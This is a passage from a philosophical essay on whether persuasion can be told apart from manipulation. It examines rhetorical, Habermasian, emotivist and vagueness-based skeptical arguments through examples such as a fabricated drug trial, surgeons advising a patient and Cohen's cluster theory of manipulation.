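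Scott's ethics also allows a distinction between persuasion and manipulation. He thinks that people who believe they have the truth in advance act as its instruments and shift their responsibility onto it. On his view, nobody can be certain, so speakers owe each other tolerance and must answer for what they do. The investigator joined what looked like a cooperative inquiry while keeping his colleagues from inquiring into what mattered. Scott can therefore say that the investigator wronged his colleagues, though it is less clear that he can say they were mistaken about the drug.

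Barry Brummett defends a stronger version in a 1976 article on "process" and "intersubjectivity". He argues that reality, for us, is the meaning of our experience, and that we get this meaning by communicating with other people, so agreement is the test of truth. Sonja Foss expressed a similar view in a 1989 book, where, according to Behr, she wrote that reality is "whatever we describe it as".

On this view, the drug saved lives as long as the specialists agreed that it did, and stopped saving them when the fraud was exposed. A lone doubter who distrusted the figures was wrong at the time and became right later without changing her mind. Brummett could answer that even a death means something to people only once they have interpreted it, but the number of patients who die doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the deaths.

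The view also gives the specialists no help once they learn of the fraud. Bengtson (2024), in *The Epistemology of Rhetoric*, accepts much of the postmodern critique of truth but objects that postmodern theories of rhetoric don't explain how we can support one claim against its competitors. Telling doctors that the truth will be whatever they come to agree on does little to help them decide whether to keep prescribing the drug.

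### An ambiguous thesis and a realist reply

James Herrick, another textbook author, also attributes his view to Scott, but it is very different from Foss's. He says that communities test ideas by arguing about them and accept as knowledge the ideas that pass. Herrick can say that the specialists thought they knew the drug worked and were wrong, whereas Foss's view leaves nothing for them to be wrong about. Harpine (2004), in *What Do You Mean, Rhetoric Is Epistemic?*, treats the contrast as evidence that the thesis has no clear meaning. Brummett had declared the thesis dead in 1990 and blamed critics for not using it in their studies of actual rhetoric, but Harpine thinks its undefined terms are a more likely cause.

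Harpine's main charge is that defenders of the thesis equivocate about "rhetoric" and "certainty". "It is certain that I will have to pay taxes" is a claim about the world, while "I feel certain that I will have to pay taxes" is a claim about me. An argument would confuse the two if it said that we have no certainty about the world, but that rhetoric fills the gap because speakers make their audiences certain of things. Those audiences gain only a feeling of certainty, which the investigator also gave his colleagues. When Steve Fuller objected that Harpine was holding rhetorical theory to "illusory" standards, Harpine replied in *Analyzing How Rhetoric is Epistemic* that he was not claiming that anything is objectively certain, only asking that arguments not change the meaning of their key terms halfway through.

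Richard Cherwitz and James Hikins agree that rhetoric helps us know things but deny that it creates the things we know. Their theory, "rhetorical perspectivism", holds that there is one world, largely independent of what we say about it, and that each person sees part of it from her own position. Behr illustrates this with five witnesses who describe the same accident in five different ways. By comparing accounts, people can correct and add to what each of them saw. A series of speeches can produce knowledge this way even if no single speech does.

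This reply blocks the inference from how we learn a truth to what makes it true. The drug never saved anyone, whatever the specialists believed. But realism doesn't by itself separate manipulation from honest error. If 4 percent of patients die with or without the drug, roughly one honest trial in ninety would by luck show a gap in the drug's favour as large as the invented one. An investigator who published such a trial would spread the same falsehood without manipulating anybody.

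### Does the denial refute itself?

People have long objected that anyone who denies that there are truths to discover claims to have discovered one. As *Realism and Antirealism* puts it, the antirealist thinks he has grasped what human knowledge is really like. If he doesn't think so, it is hard to see what he is asserting.

Aikin (2011), in *The Rhetorical Theory of Argument is Self-Defeating*, raises a version of this objection against the view that arguments are attempts to win an audience's assent and are good to the extent that they win it. His first argument, which he calls "quick and dirty", is that he has heard the case for the theory and wasn't convinced, so by the theory's own standard it isn't a very good case. A rhetorical theorist may reply that the case was meant for other people. But Aikin is a philosopher who teaches writing, so he belongs to the audiences that two of the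 theory's defenders, James Crosswhite and Chaïm Perelman, claim to address. Still, one unconvinced reader proves little, because an argument can be effective without convincing everyone.

Aikin's more careful argument is about someone who does accept the theory. He admits that he was convinced by almost everything Bill Clinton said, but would hardly call it true. Noticing that a speech was designed to win your agreement makes you wary of the belief it gave you. If arguments led you to accept the rhetorical theory, then according to the theory, those arguments were also just devices for winning your agreement, and they are good only because they won it. Taking the theory more seriously therefore gives you less reason to believe it. In another paper, Aikin adds that listeners don't knowingly change their minds unless they think the new view is closer to the truth.

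A juror can accept the defense lawyer's argument about distance even after learning that the lawyer chose it only to win, because anyone can check whether the distance supports the conclusion. But the rhetorical theory doesn't allow for this check. If a good argument is just one that wins assent, the juror has nothing to assess except her own inclination to agree.

Christopher Tindale, who defends the rhetorical theory, suggests that it may not be inconsistent to use argument to show that argument lacks the value people give it. He has a point, since you can show that a calculator is faulty by getting it to give two different totals for the same sum. But you have then discovered something true about the calculator, and a theorist who measures truth by agreement can't say the same of her discovery about argument.

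Aikin doesn't claim to have vindicated rational argument, and he thinks more modest theories, which treat persuading an audience as one of several ways an argument can succeed, are probably true. His objection is strongest against views like Brummett's and weaker against those of Fish and Rorty, who state their positions carefully.

### Standards with a history

In his essay "Rhetoric" (1989), the literary theorist Stanley Fish describes a quarrel going back to antiquity between people who want to measure speech against neutral facts and people who think that speakers once had to argue for every supposedly neutral standard. Fish takes the second side. On this view, what counts as evidence in medicine, for example, results from past arguments among doctors. Fish doesn't deny that some things are true, and he thinks his view should change little in practice, because a doctor who learns that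 her standards have a history still has those standards.

Bowles (2026), in *Using Stasis Theory as a Heuristic for Examining Epistemological Dilemmas*, reports that Fish took a similar position in 2019. Fish holds that truth emerges when people inquire according to their field's protocols for evidence and argument, and that the results are good enough for most purposes. So he readily condemns the investigator, because medicine requires the patients in a trial to exist and the investigator was counting on his colleagues to believe that they did.

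Bowles objects that Fish never firmly defends one set of protocols as better than another, and comes close to recommending the established ones because they are established. This matters when the two sides of a dispute follow different protocols. Suppose a drug company founded its own journals and let investigators "estimate" patients who had never enrolled. Fish could say that the company's trials were worthless by medicine's standards, but the company could reply that they met its own.

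Manipulators usually break rules while pretending to follow them, rather than openly proposing new ones. In such cases we can use a standard that both sides accept and don't need one that stands outside every human practice. A shared standard also lets us separate persuasion from manipulation without taking a side on the cause being argued for, because doctors who disagree about a drug can agree that its trial needed real patients.

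### Rorty on reasons, causes and force

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty*, the philosopher's principal target was the idea of knowledge as a mental mirroring of the world outside the mind. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty grants that the world is out there, but he holds that only sentences can be true or false, and that sentences belong to languages, which people made. On his view, we can learn from the world that a sentence in our language is false, but not which language to speak.

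People who give up one way of talking for another often can't justify the change by neutral argument, since any argument has to use one or the other. Rorty therefore doubts that we can always distinguish the reasons for such a change from its mere causes. Rondel (2011), in *On Rorty's Evangelical Metaphilosophy*, quotes his comparison of these people to those who realize they loathe their job. They may well find a new one, but it isn't clear they have criteria for choosing it.

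Rorty doesn't entirely give up the contrast between reasons and causes. He thinks that within a shared language we can start from the obvious difference between Socratic conversation and hypnosis and work towards messier cases such as brainwashing and media hype. He sees no neat line between persuasion and force, but doesn't think this distinction is any fuzzier than most. He also relies on the distinction, because his ideal liberal society changes through persuasion rather than force and is content to call "true" whatever results from free and open encounters.

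The specialists share a language in which counting deaths settles whether the drug works, so Rorty can say that it didn't work, even though they were justified in believing it did. He has more trouble saying whether the investigator used persuasion or force, because the investigator threatened nobody. Rorty's best answer is that an encounter isn't open if one side has invented the evidence. But then an open encounter is one in which everyone has a chance to speak and nobody hides relevant facts, and we can't tell whether anyone hid them without some idea of what they were.

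Rondel finds a similar dependence throughout Rorty's work. Rorty demands criteria for the old philosophical distinctions he attacks, but presents his own proposals, in effect, as promising ideas that we should try. This protects him from refuting himself, since he doesn't claim that his suggestions are true. But Rondel thinks many of Rorty's most daring theses are hard to make sense of without the distinction between rhetoric and logic, which Rorty suggests is untenable. Also, if Rorty only invites us to stop relying on some contrast between reasons and causes, people who find it useful for describing what the surgeon did can easily decline and keep using it.

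### Persuading some people and convincing everyone

*ISSA Proceedings 2010* (2010) recounts that scholars of speech once associated argument with conviction and emotion with persuasion. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca instead distinguish conviction from persuasion by the audience whose agreement the speaker claims. A speaker who aims to persuade claims that the argument is valid only for a particular audience, while one who aims to convince claims the agreement of every reasonable person, a group they call the universal audience.

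This gives speakers a useful test. If a politician promises farmers higher food prices and shoppers lower ones, her arguments work only as long as neither group hears the other's, so she could not address them to everyone. But speaking to a particular audience isn't always manipulative. A priest who argues from scripture to her own congregation can be honest even though she doesn't expect her argument to persuade an atheist.

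The invented trial is a more serious problem. In a passage Aikin quotes, Perelman describes the universal audience as everyone "rational and competent" on the issue. The investigator wrote for exactly those people, and they agreed with him. Perelman could reply that they would not have agreed if they had known the patients didn't exist. This is surely right, but it adds a condition about what is true, and if we can use that condition, we don't need the audience's agreement to judge the argument.

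Speakers have to imagine the universal audience because it never actually gathers, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca acknowledge that each culture has its own conception of it. A fanatic can imagine a universal audience that agrees with him and dismiss everyone else as unreasonable.

### Talking to agree and talking to win

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by what the speaker is doing. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he separates communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get a result. Someone acting communicatively claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she means it, and she is obliged to defend these claims if challenged. Strategic action can be open, as when a union threatens to strike, or concealed. Habermas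 calls it manipulation when someone acts strategically while deliberately making others believe he is acting communicatively.

This fits the investigator very well. He presented his figures as true and himself as sincere, and his plan would have failed if his colleagues had found out what he was doing. Even if a later trial showed that the drug does save 20 patients in every 1,000, the specialists would have been right by luck, and the investigator would still have manipulated them.

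Habermas's distinction doesn't require speakers without interests, so it can still apply even though nearly everyone who argues also wants to win. Honest scientists hope for grants and prizes, and Fish doubts that anybody can speak from outside her own interests and beliefs. But a scientist with real data could admit that she was hoping for a prize without making her data any worse, whereas the investigator couldn't admit that he had made up the patients. Habermas has more difficulty with open pressure. On his account, Irving's threat to sulk is open strategic action, like the union's threat to strike, so Habermas has the same trouble as Susser and colleagues in explaining why people call Irving's threat manipulation.

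In the 1970s Habermas also explained truth as what people would agree on in an ideal discussion, where only the better argument had any force. This account doesn't count the specialists' belief as true merely because they agreed, since the fraud made their discussion far from ideal. But the honest, unlucky trial might have led to agreement in a discussion free of deception and pressure, and the drug would still have been useless. Habermas later gave up the theory, and his distinction between communicative and strategic action doesn't depend on it.

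The distinction needs only fairly ordinary truths, such as whether the patients existed and whether the investigator knew that they didn't. Most of what Scott, Fish and Rorty say about truth is compatible with facts of this kind. However, a surgeon who tells her patient that an operation is worth the risk is making a claim about value as well as survival, and nobody can check the claim about value by counting patients.

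## Whether moral argument can be more than influence

A surgeon who tells her patient that an operation is "worth the risk" may just be expressing her approval and trying to get the patient to approve too, without reporting any fact that the patient doesn't already know. Emotivists think that moral and other evaluative statements generally work like this. Their theory, which A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson made prominent in the 1930s and 1940s, gives skeptics an argument that doesn't depend on doubts about ordinary facts. If people who argue about morality are only trying to change each other's attitudes, it is hard to see how some of them could be manipulating and others not.

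### Stevenson on reasons and persuasion

In *Facts and Values* (1963), Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief, where the two beliefs can't both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where the two attitudes can't both be satisfied. When a union and a company argue about whether workers ought to earn more, they usually disagree in both ways, but their disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company says that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anybody's attitude to wages now. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the argument ends, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

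Words such as "good" and "just" suit these arguments because they have emotive meaning, a tendency to express attitudes and evoke them in others. Stevenson's rough model was that "this is good" means "I approve of this; do so as well". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he thought its command was too blunt and worried that it made moral discussion look like an attempt at conquest. But people who disagree in attitude may both be willing to change.

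Stevenson divided the ways of changing attitudes through language into rational and persuasive methods. Rational methods give reasons, which for Stevenson include any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. Persuasive methods rely on things like metaphor, rhythm and the emotive force of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is Martin Luther King repeating "I have a dream". Stevenson's "persuasion" is therefore roughly non-rational influence through language.

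A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotive meaning, to redirect people's attitudes. Stevenson imagines a community that calls people "cultured" if they are widely read and know about the arts. The community admires such people, so the word becomes a compliment. Then someone who cares more about imaginative sensitivity announces that the "real meaning" of culture is imaginative sensitivity. If others accept the definition, they will admire sensitive people more and well-read people less. Stevenson also quotes a character in Aldous Huxley's *Eyeless in Gaza*, who jokes that brewers favour "true temperance", meaning claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

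Both sides in the dispute about manipulation can be accused of changing what a word covers while keeping its power to praise or condemn. A skeptic does this by saying that "real" manipulation includes every appeal to feeling, and a defender of the distinction does it by reserving "persuasion" for the giving of reasons.

Stevenson imagines two people who agree about all the consequences of a public dole, or state payments to the poor, but one is sympathetic and favours it while the other is cold and opposes it. No rational method can settle their disagreement, since neither has made a mistake about the facts. But the sympathetic one may describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other begins to care about them. Stevenson sees no reason to scorn this kind of persuasion, because he thinks our personalities can grow only through such contact with other people.

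However, Stevenson thought it important to distinguish persuasion from rational demonstration. A persuasive definition can gain a spurious appeal by "masking itself in the guise of a logical analysis". In his example, the new definition of "culture" works partly because the community doesn't notice that anyone is influencing it. So although he defended non-rational influence, his complaint about some of it resembles Susser and colleagues' complaint about hidden influence.

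### MacIntyre's argument

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that emotivism leaves no real distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. He starts from Immanuel Kant's contrast between treating people as ends and treating them merely as means. His argument can be set out like this:

1. If emotivism is true, moral statements only express the speaker's attitudes and try to change other people's. So there are no impersonal moral reasons, which would have force whatever anyone's attitudes were.
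2. Treating someone as an end in a moral argument requires offering her impersonal reasons and leaving her to judge them.
3. Someone who uses whatever will move her instead is treating her as a means, which is manipulative.
4. So if emotivism is true, everyone who argues about morality treats the listener as a means.
5. So if emotivism is true, there is no distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative moral argument.

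MacIntyre regards this as a serious charge against emotivism. He rejects emotivism as a theory of what moral words mean but thinks modern people largely talk and act as if it were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* calls this a "culture of emotivism". One of MacIntyre's representative figures is the bureaucratic manager, who treats ends as neutral and cares only about efficiency, according to johnnyphilosophy's *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), a reader's notes on the book.

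A skeptic can accept MacIntyre's whole argument, add that emotivism is true, and conclude that the distinction was an illusion. MacIntyre can't refute her just by showing that this conclusion is unwelcome, because a theory can have disastrous effects and still be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Emotivists had faced similar complaints before. Brand Blanshard warned in 1949 that general acceptance of a strong form of emotivism would be an "international disaster", and Yale had denied Stevenson tenure, apparently because he thought reason might be unable to settle some moral disputes.

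### Telling someone and getting her to do it

R. M. Hare agreed with Stevenson that moral statements do more than describe, but denied that their meaning lies in their influence. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he distinguished telling someone to do something from getting her to do it. Once you understand my instruction to shut the door, I have told you to shut it, whether or not you do. If you refuse and I offer you money, I am trying to get you to shut it.

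The meaning of a speaker's words can conflict with the effect she wants them to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker whose listener likes to annoy her by doing the opposite of what she asks. When she wants the window open, she tells him to keep it closed. Her instruction is inconsistent with what she is trying to get him to do, so its meaning can't be the effect she wants. Instructions also have logical properties that don't depend on influencing anyone. "Close the window and open that same window" is inconsistent even if nobody hears it.

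According to the New World Encyclopedia, Hare wanted to protect rational moral argument from the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he gave an example of such an argument. A creditor says he ought to have his debtor imprisoned, but he owes money to someone else on exactly the same terms. To be consistent, he must say that his own creditor ought to imprison him. If he can't accept that, he has to withdraw his claim about the debtor. The argument depends on what the creditor is willing to accept, so a fanatic who is content to go to prison can escape it. But it also shows the creditor an inconsistency he can check for himself.

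Hare's distinction may not damage Stevenson's theory of meaning, because Stevenson identified a word's meaning with a long-standing tendency, not with what a speaker intends on one occasion. He compared this tendency to coffee's power to stimulate, which coffee keeps even if it fails to wake a particular drinker. The distinction does more damage to MacIntyre's argument, because it shows that a speaker can express an attitude without using whatever will move the listener. The surgeon can say "I think you ought to have the operation" and then leave the patient to decide.

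But the line between telling and getting doesn't match the line between persuasion and manipulation. A friend who openly begs you to stop drinking is trying to get you to stop without manipulating you, while much of Iago's manipulation of Othello consists of telling him things. Telling someone what to do also doesn't give her a reason to do it. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2019) objects that a moral instruction, as Hare understands it, is like a recipe, which tells you what to do if you want the dish but gives you no reason to make it.

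### Whether emotivists can have impersonal reasons

Richard Brandt raised a similar objection to Stevenson in 1950. Suppose someone turns against socialized medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. If a reason is anything that alters attitudes, the threat of expulsion seems as relevant as public health. Stevenson replied that he had only been describing how people argue. To call the threat irrelevant is to say that it *ought* not to influence the man's judgment. That is a further moral judgment, which an emotivist can make as sincerely as anyone else.

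Emotivists can also condemn things that nobody minds. Blanshard imagined a rabbit dying in agony in a trap, and objected that on their view its suffering isn't bad until someone disapproves of it. But emotivism is a theory of what we do when we call suffering bad. It doesn't imply that our disapproval makes it bad, and an emotivist may well disapprove of animals suffering unnoticed.

MacIntyre could answer that the same problem arises again. If the man insists that his club is relevant, the emotivist can express disapproval of his reasoning, but the man can express approval of it, and there is nothing else to appeal to. This describes emotivism fairly if an impersonal reason must have force independently of every attitude. But it doesn't follow that the emotivist's reasons are personal in the sense that they matter only because she is the one speaking.

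Allan Gibbard, who helped develop emotivism into expressivism, gives a better account of this difference. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he holds that calling an act rational expresses acceptance of a system of norms that permits it. Accepting a norm commits you to more than liking something does. If you like coffee, you needn't think that people who hate it are mistaken, or that you should still drink it if your taste changes. If you accept a norm against cruelty, you can apply it to people who reject it, and to yourself if you ever come to enjoy being cruel.

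On this view, moral argument can consist largely of showing people what the norms they already accept commit them to. The man with the club presumably thinks that judges shouldn't decide cases to please their friends. Someone could ask him why a voter should decide about hospitals that way, and leave him to find an answer. The question influences him, but it does so by helping him see whether his own norms are consistent. Gibbard can't promise that everyone who reasons consistently will reach the same norms. MacIntyre wants standards that bind even people who would never accept them, and an expressivist can endorse such standards without being able to prove them.

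### A trip to the cinema

The claim that treating someone as an end requires impersonal moral reasons is even easier to doubt. In one of Stevenson's examples, two friends are deciding how to spend an evening. One wants to go to the cinema and mentions that a Greta Garbo film is showing, because she knows the other admires Garbo. The other replies that Toscanini is conducting at the symphony. Neither supposes that some moral truth decides the matter. But the first friend is manipulating the other if she knows the film closed last week, and she isn't if it is still showing.

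MacIntyre might reply that even this conversation depends on an impersonal standard, since the Garbo film is a good reason for an admirer of Garbo to go to the cinema. Perhaps it does, but an emotivist about morality can accept that standard too. Only someone who extends emotivism to every claim about good reasons has to explain the standard away, and she can say about it what Gibbard says about moral norms.

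The same contrast applies to the public dole. The sympathetic speaker may describe a real hungry family or an invented one, and she may admit or conceal that she owns a company that will be paid to run the scheme. As with the invented patients, whether the family exists and whether she conceals her interest are ordinary matters of fact, so we can tell the influences apart without assuming there is any moral truth about the dole.

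A skeptic will ask why the difference matters if no moral truth forbids deception. The emotivist can answer that it matters because people object to being deceived, and she objects on their behalf. She can't prove that somebody who doesn't care about deception is mistaken, but on her view she can't prove that about somebody who doesn't care about torture either. Emotivism therefore gives us no special reason to give up the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. If we should give it up because it rests on attitudes, we should also give up the moral distinction between a torturer and a surgeon.

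Honesty about facts and motives doesn't settle every case, though. Irving's threat to sulk is honest. Or suppose the hungry family is real, but the speaker describes it for an hour, until her listener can think of nothing else. Noggle would ask whether the listener now feels more pity than the situation warrants, but the cold person and the sympathetic one will probably disagree about that.

### The missionary

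Ludwig Wittgenstein made a narrower claim in *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life. He imagines meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. He says he would give them reasons, but asks how far those reasons would go. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion," he writes, and he gives the example of missionaries converting native people.

The remark concerns people who share too few premises for either side to give the other's reasons any weight. It isn't about moral statements in particular, and it doesn't imply that all argument is really persuasion. The surgeon and her patient rarely share so few premises. They probably agree that death is bad, that pain matters and that survival figures are evidence, so they have plenty to reason about.

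It is also hard to know when reasons have run out. Stevenson thought nobody had shown that people who agree about the facts will always agree about values, but he considered this a useful assumption because it makes people look for facts they have missed. A missionary who concludes in her first week that argument is useless may not have learned the language well enough.

Even where reasons do run out, there are different ways to try to change people's minds. One missionary opens a clinic, tells her stories and openly says that she hopes to convert people. Another looks up the date of an eclipse in an almanac and announces that his god will darken the sun. If the villagers already believe that only a god could foretell an eclipse, the second missionary comes closer than the first to giving them a reason by their own standards, but he has to hide the almanac from them.

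## Whether a concept without sharp boundaries marks a real difference

We can easily distinguish the missionary who openly tries to convert the villagers from the one who hides his almanac. But we can imagine any number of missionaries between them, each slightly less open than the last, and nobody could say which was the first to manipulate anyone. According to the vagueness objection, this is because influence varies by degrees and there is no boundary to find.

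### Five surgeons

Suppose five surgeons advise the same patient about the same operation:

- One says that 90 patients in 100 survive and 10 die.
- One says only that 90 survive.
- One says only that 90 survive, and says it warmly, as someone on the patient's side.
- One does the same and urges her to decide soon.
- One does all of this and adds that the patient will lose her place unless she agrees by Friday, which is false.

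Most people would say that the surgeon who gives both figures isn't manipulating the patient and that the surgeon who invents a deadline is. The skeptic replies:

1. We can add more surgeons to the series until each differs only trivially from the next, for example by speaking very slightly more warmly.
2. A trivial difference can't make one surgeon a manipulator if her neighbour isn't one.
3. So either every surgeon in the series manipulates the patient or none of them does.
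4. So the distinction between persuasion and manipulation doesn't mark a real difference.

The first step is less secure than it looks, because influence doesn't vary smoothly in every respect. A voice can become warmer by tiny amounts, but a deadline is either real or invented. The skeptic can fill this gap with surgeons who exaggerate a real deadline by an hour, a day or a week. But her series then contains a fairly sharp line between surgeons who say only what they believe and surgeons who don't. That line isn't the one between persuasion and manipulation, since people can manipulate each other without lying.

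### From a single scale to a list of features

Philosophers have described the gradual change from persuasion to manipulation in at least three ways, some of which make a principled line between the two harder to defend than others.

In *Harm to Self*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg places ways of getting people to act on a single "spectrum of force" that runs from compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He thinks the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting her to act falls somewhere in the manipulation and persuasion part of the spectrum. If he is right, "manipulative" is vague in the same way as "hot". We may not know how much force makes an influence manipulative, but we can still rank influences by force.

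Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, argues that a scale of pressure puts influences in the wrong order. In one case, a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you give him your shoes. In another, a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for your shoes. You may find the offer much harder to resist, yet people would normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative. Feinberg could call the offer an enticement, but then an influence's place on his scale wouldn't tell us how hard it is to resist. Other manipulative influences involve no pressure, as when someone lists her preferred option first because she knows this makes people more likely to choose it.

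In his 2009 book on manipulation, Sapir Handelman suggests several dimensions. One runs from rational persuasion to coercion, another runs from rational persuasion to lying, and a third measures how much control the influence exerts. These dimensions describe the surgeons better, because urgency adds pressure, while the false deadline adds both pressure and deception. Handelman says that manipulation looks like "a weird mixture of persuasion, coercion, and deception". Cohen objects that this description doesn't tell us which mixtures are manipulative. He also doubts that the ingredients can mix, since persuasion provides information and deception conceals it. The second objection seems weaker, because a surgeon can inform a patient about survival and mislead him about recovery in the same conversation.

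In 1995, Felicia Ackerman connected manipulation with a list of features rather than fixed dimensions. The list includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation. No feature is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative. She calls this "combinatorial vagueness", a term from the philosopher William Alston. As Jongepier and Klenk explain, a term is vague in this way if many conditions bear on whether it applies but we can't sharply separate the combinations that are enough from those that aren't.

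Two cases in Noggle's 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*, show why someone might think this. In one, which may be only a legend, B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. In the other, an adult sulks until his friend gives in. The students hid what they were doing and put no obvious pressure on Skinner, while the sulker pressured his friend openly. Noggle asked what, if anything, unites such cases. If Ackerman is right, nothing has to, and drawing a line is harder than finding a point on a scale, because we don't know how much pressure would make up for a lack of concealment.

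### Operating a person like a machine

Noggle disagrees with Cohen about what manipulation is, but calls Cohen's theory by far the most sophisticated defence of the view that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture it. In the chapter *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen begins from the point that supports the ubiquity objection, arguing that rational persuasion and other influences are so intertwined that we can't identify manipulation by contrasting the two. Most mixtures are unremarkable, but if we gradually change certain features of an influence, we eventually reach a threshold at which we start to see it as manipulation.

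Cohen says that at that threshold we see one person as operating another like a machine. He calls this metaphor "mechanification" and thinks it is part of the concept of manipulation. It fits the word "manipulate", which comes from the Latin for "hand" and can also mean handling machinery. It also fits how people describe manipulators, as pushing buttons and pulling strings.

Cohen lists ten criteria that help to make an influence manipulation:

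- what kind of intention the influencer has
- how intense the intention is
- whether she gets into the target's head
- whether she exploits a psychological vulnerability
- whether the influence bypasses or subverts the target's rational control
- whether it lacks transparency
- how it affects the target
- whether she exercises it for her own sake
- whether the target becomes a pawn in her larger plan
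- how little influence people would expect in that situation

None of the ten criteria is necessary for an influence to count as manipulation. "Manipulation" is a cluster concept, and the more of the criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case.

The theory explains why some lies don't seem manipulative. For example, a passerby asks Smith, who is in a bad mood, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows that it does, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has deceived the passerby, but he hasn't studied him, exploited his weaknesses or made him part of any plan.

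Cohen also gives opposite cases, in which he thinks people are manipulated without being misled. In one, Gabby doesn't mind whether she chooses A or D, but Daphne would benefit greatly if Gabby chose D. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B, later to move from B to C, and finally to move from C to D. Gabby never realizes that Daphne planned this from the start. Cohen says Daphne manipulated Gabby, even though Gabby reasoned well at every step and was content with D all along. Noggle could reply that Gabby did make a mistake, because she mistook Daphne's scheme for a series of separate suggestions.

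Another pair of cases is meant to show that we need some grasp of manipulation before we can apply any definition of it. In the first, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her about the useful people she could meet. He also hopes she will bring a friend he is interested in. Cohen doesn't consider this manipulation. In the second, David knows Dina is interested in him, and he approaches her with the same truthful advice and hope. Cohen thinks this is manipulation, although the definitions he discusses don't mention who starts a conversation.

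But a definition doesn't have to mention it. By seeking Dina out, David may lead her to think he wants to see her there, and an account of manipulation as trickery can count that as a false impression. So the example doesn't show that definitions must fail. The failure of existing definitions is some evidence that none will succeed, but philosophers have worked on this concept for only about fifty years.

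The machine metaphor raises a different difficulty. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, a later chapter, Cohen calls treating others as machines the "essence" of manipulation, which sounds like the kind of necessary condition that a cluster concept lacks. He can probably reconcile this with his view of manipulation as a cluster concept by saying that the metaphor fits every case, but because of different features in different cases. However, whether it fits depends on how we perceive the influence. If the patient sees nothing mechanical in her surgeon's warmth but her sister does, it's unclear what would show that either was mistaken. Cohen accepts some such disagreement, since he expects people to agree only about paradigm cases.

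### Day and night

The argument about the five surgeons would also prove that there is no difference between day and night. It gets darker gradually, and no single second seems to turn day into night, but noon and midnight are still different. To resolve this puzzle, some philosophers say there is a precise cutoff that we can't discover, while others say that statements about dusk can be partly true. Whichever is right, we have better reason to think that the surgeon who invents a deadline differs from the one who gives both figures than to think that trivial differences never add up.

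Jongepier and Klenk make a similar point by adapting a remark by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell. There are no necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mountain, and mountains fade into hills, but this doesn't stop geologists from studying them or climbers from climbing them. The comparison works only if manipulation has clear cases. Some take Marcia Baron's description of manipulation as "too varied" for analysis to mean that it has no core cases, but Jongepier and Klenk reply that it has some, such as Iago's treatment of Othello. Cohen, who has the most detailed theory of manipulation's vagueness, finds no clear boundary between manipulative and non-manipulative influence but agrees that there are clear cases of both, so his theory doesn't support the skeptic's conclusion.

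An untypical member of a category can still be a clear member. A penguin, for example, is not a typical bird, but it is undoubtedly a bird. Some theorists conclude that typicality and membership are fundamentally different. The psychologist Hampton disagrees and proposes a version of prototype theory that uses a threshold to account for both. On either view, Skinner's students may be very unlike Iago and still be clear manipulators. We therefore can't infer how many cases are undecided from Cohen's continuum of more to less typical cases.

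### Two cases and three features

The skeptic does better if she admits that there are clear cases but denies that they help us with the others. We can condemn Iago without a theory, but we want one for slanted wording, emotional advertisements and well-timed requests, and nearly all of these may fall between the clear cases. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation as important in theory but "hard to sustain in practice", because many interactions contain elements of both. Law has a similar problem. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) argues that vague wording makes some but not all legal requirements indeterminate, and he tentatively adds that the indeterminacy isn't marginal.

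Nobody has measured how much influence falls between clear persuasion and clear manipulation. Disputed cases naturally fall there, because people seldom argue about clear ones. But, importantly, although we can tell which of two moments at dusk is darker, we may be unable to tell which of two influences is closer to clear manipulation.

Daphne's case can be compared with that of Cohen's beggar, who watches a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop and only then asks the father for money. The father's children are watching, his hand is already in his pocket, and it would be embarrassing to buy luxuries in front of a poor man. The father gives, which fits his values. Cohen considers the beggar manipulative, though some would say the beggar just picked a good moment to ask.

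The table scores each case from 0 to 3 on three features. The scores are rough estimates, but others would make the same point.

| Feature | Daphne | The beggar |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 3 | 1 |
| Pressure | 0 | 2 |
| Use of a weakness | 1 | 2 |
| Total, if all three count equally | 4 | 5 |
| Total, if concealment counts double | 7 | 6 |

The beggar is more manipulative than Daphne if the features count equally, but less manipulative if concealment counts double. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about both cases and disagree about which was worse, or about which was manipulation at all. Many of the rival definitions give all the weight to one feature. Susser and colleagues look for concealment, so they would be much more suspicious of Daphne, while someone who thinks of manipulation as pressure would be more suspicious of the beggar.

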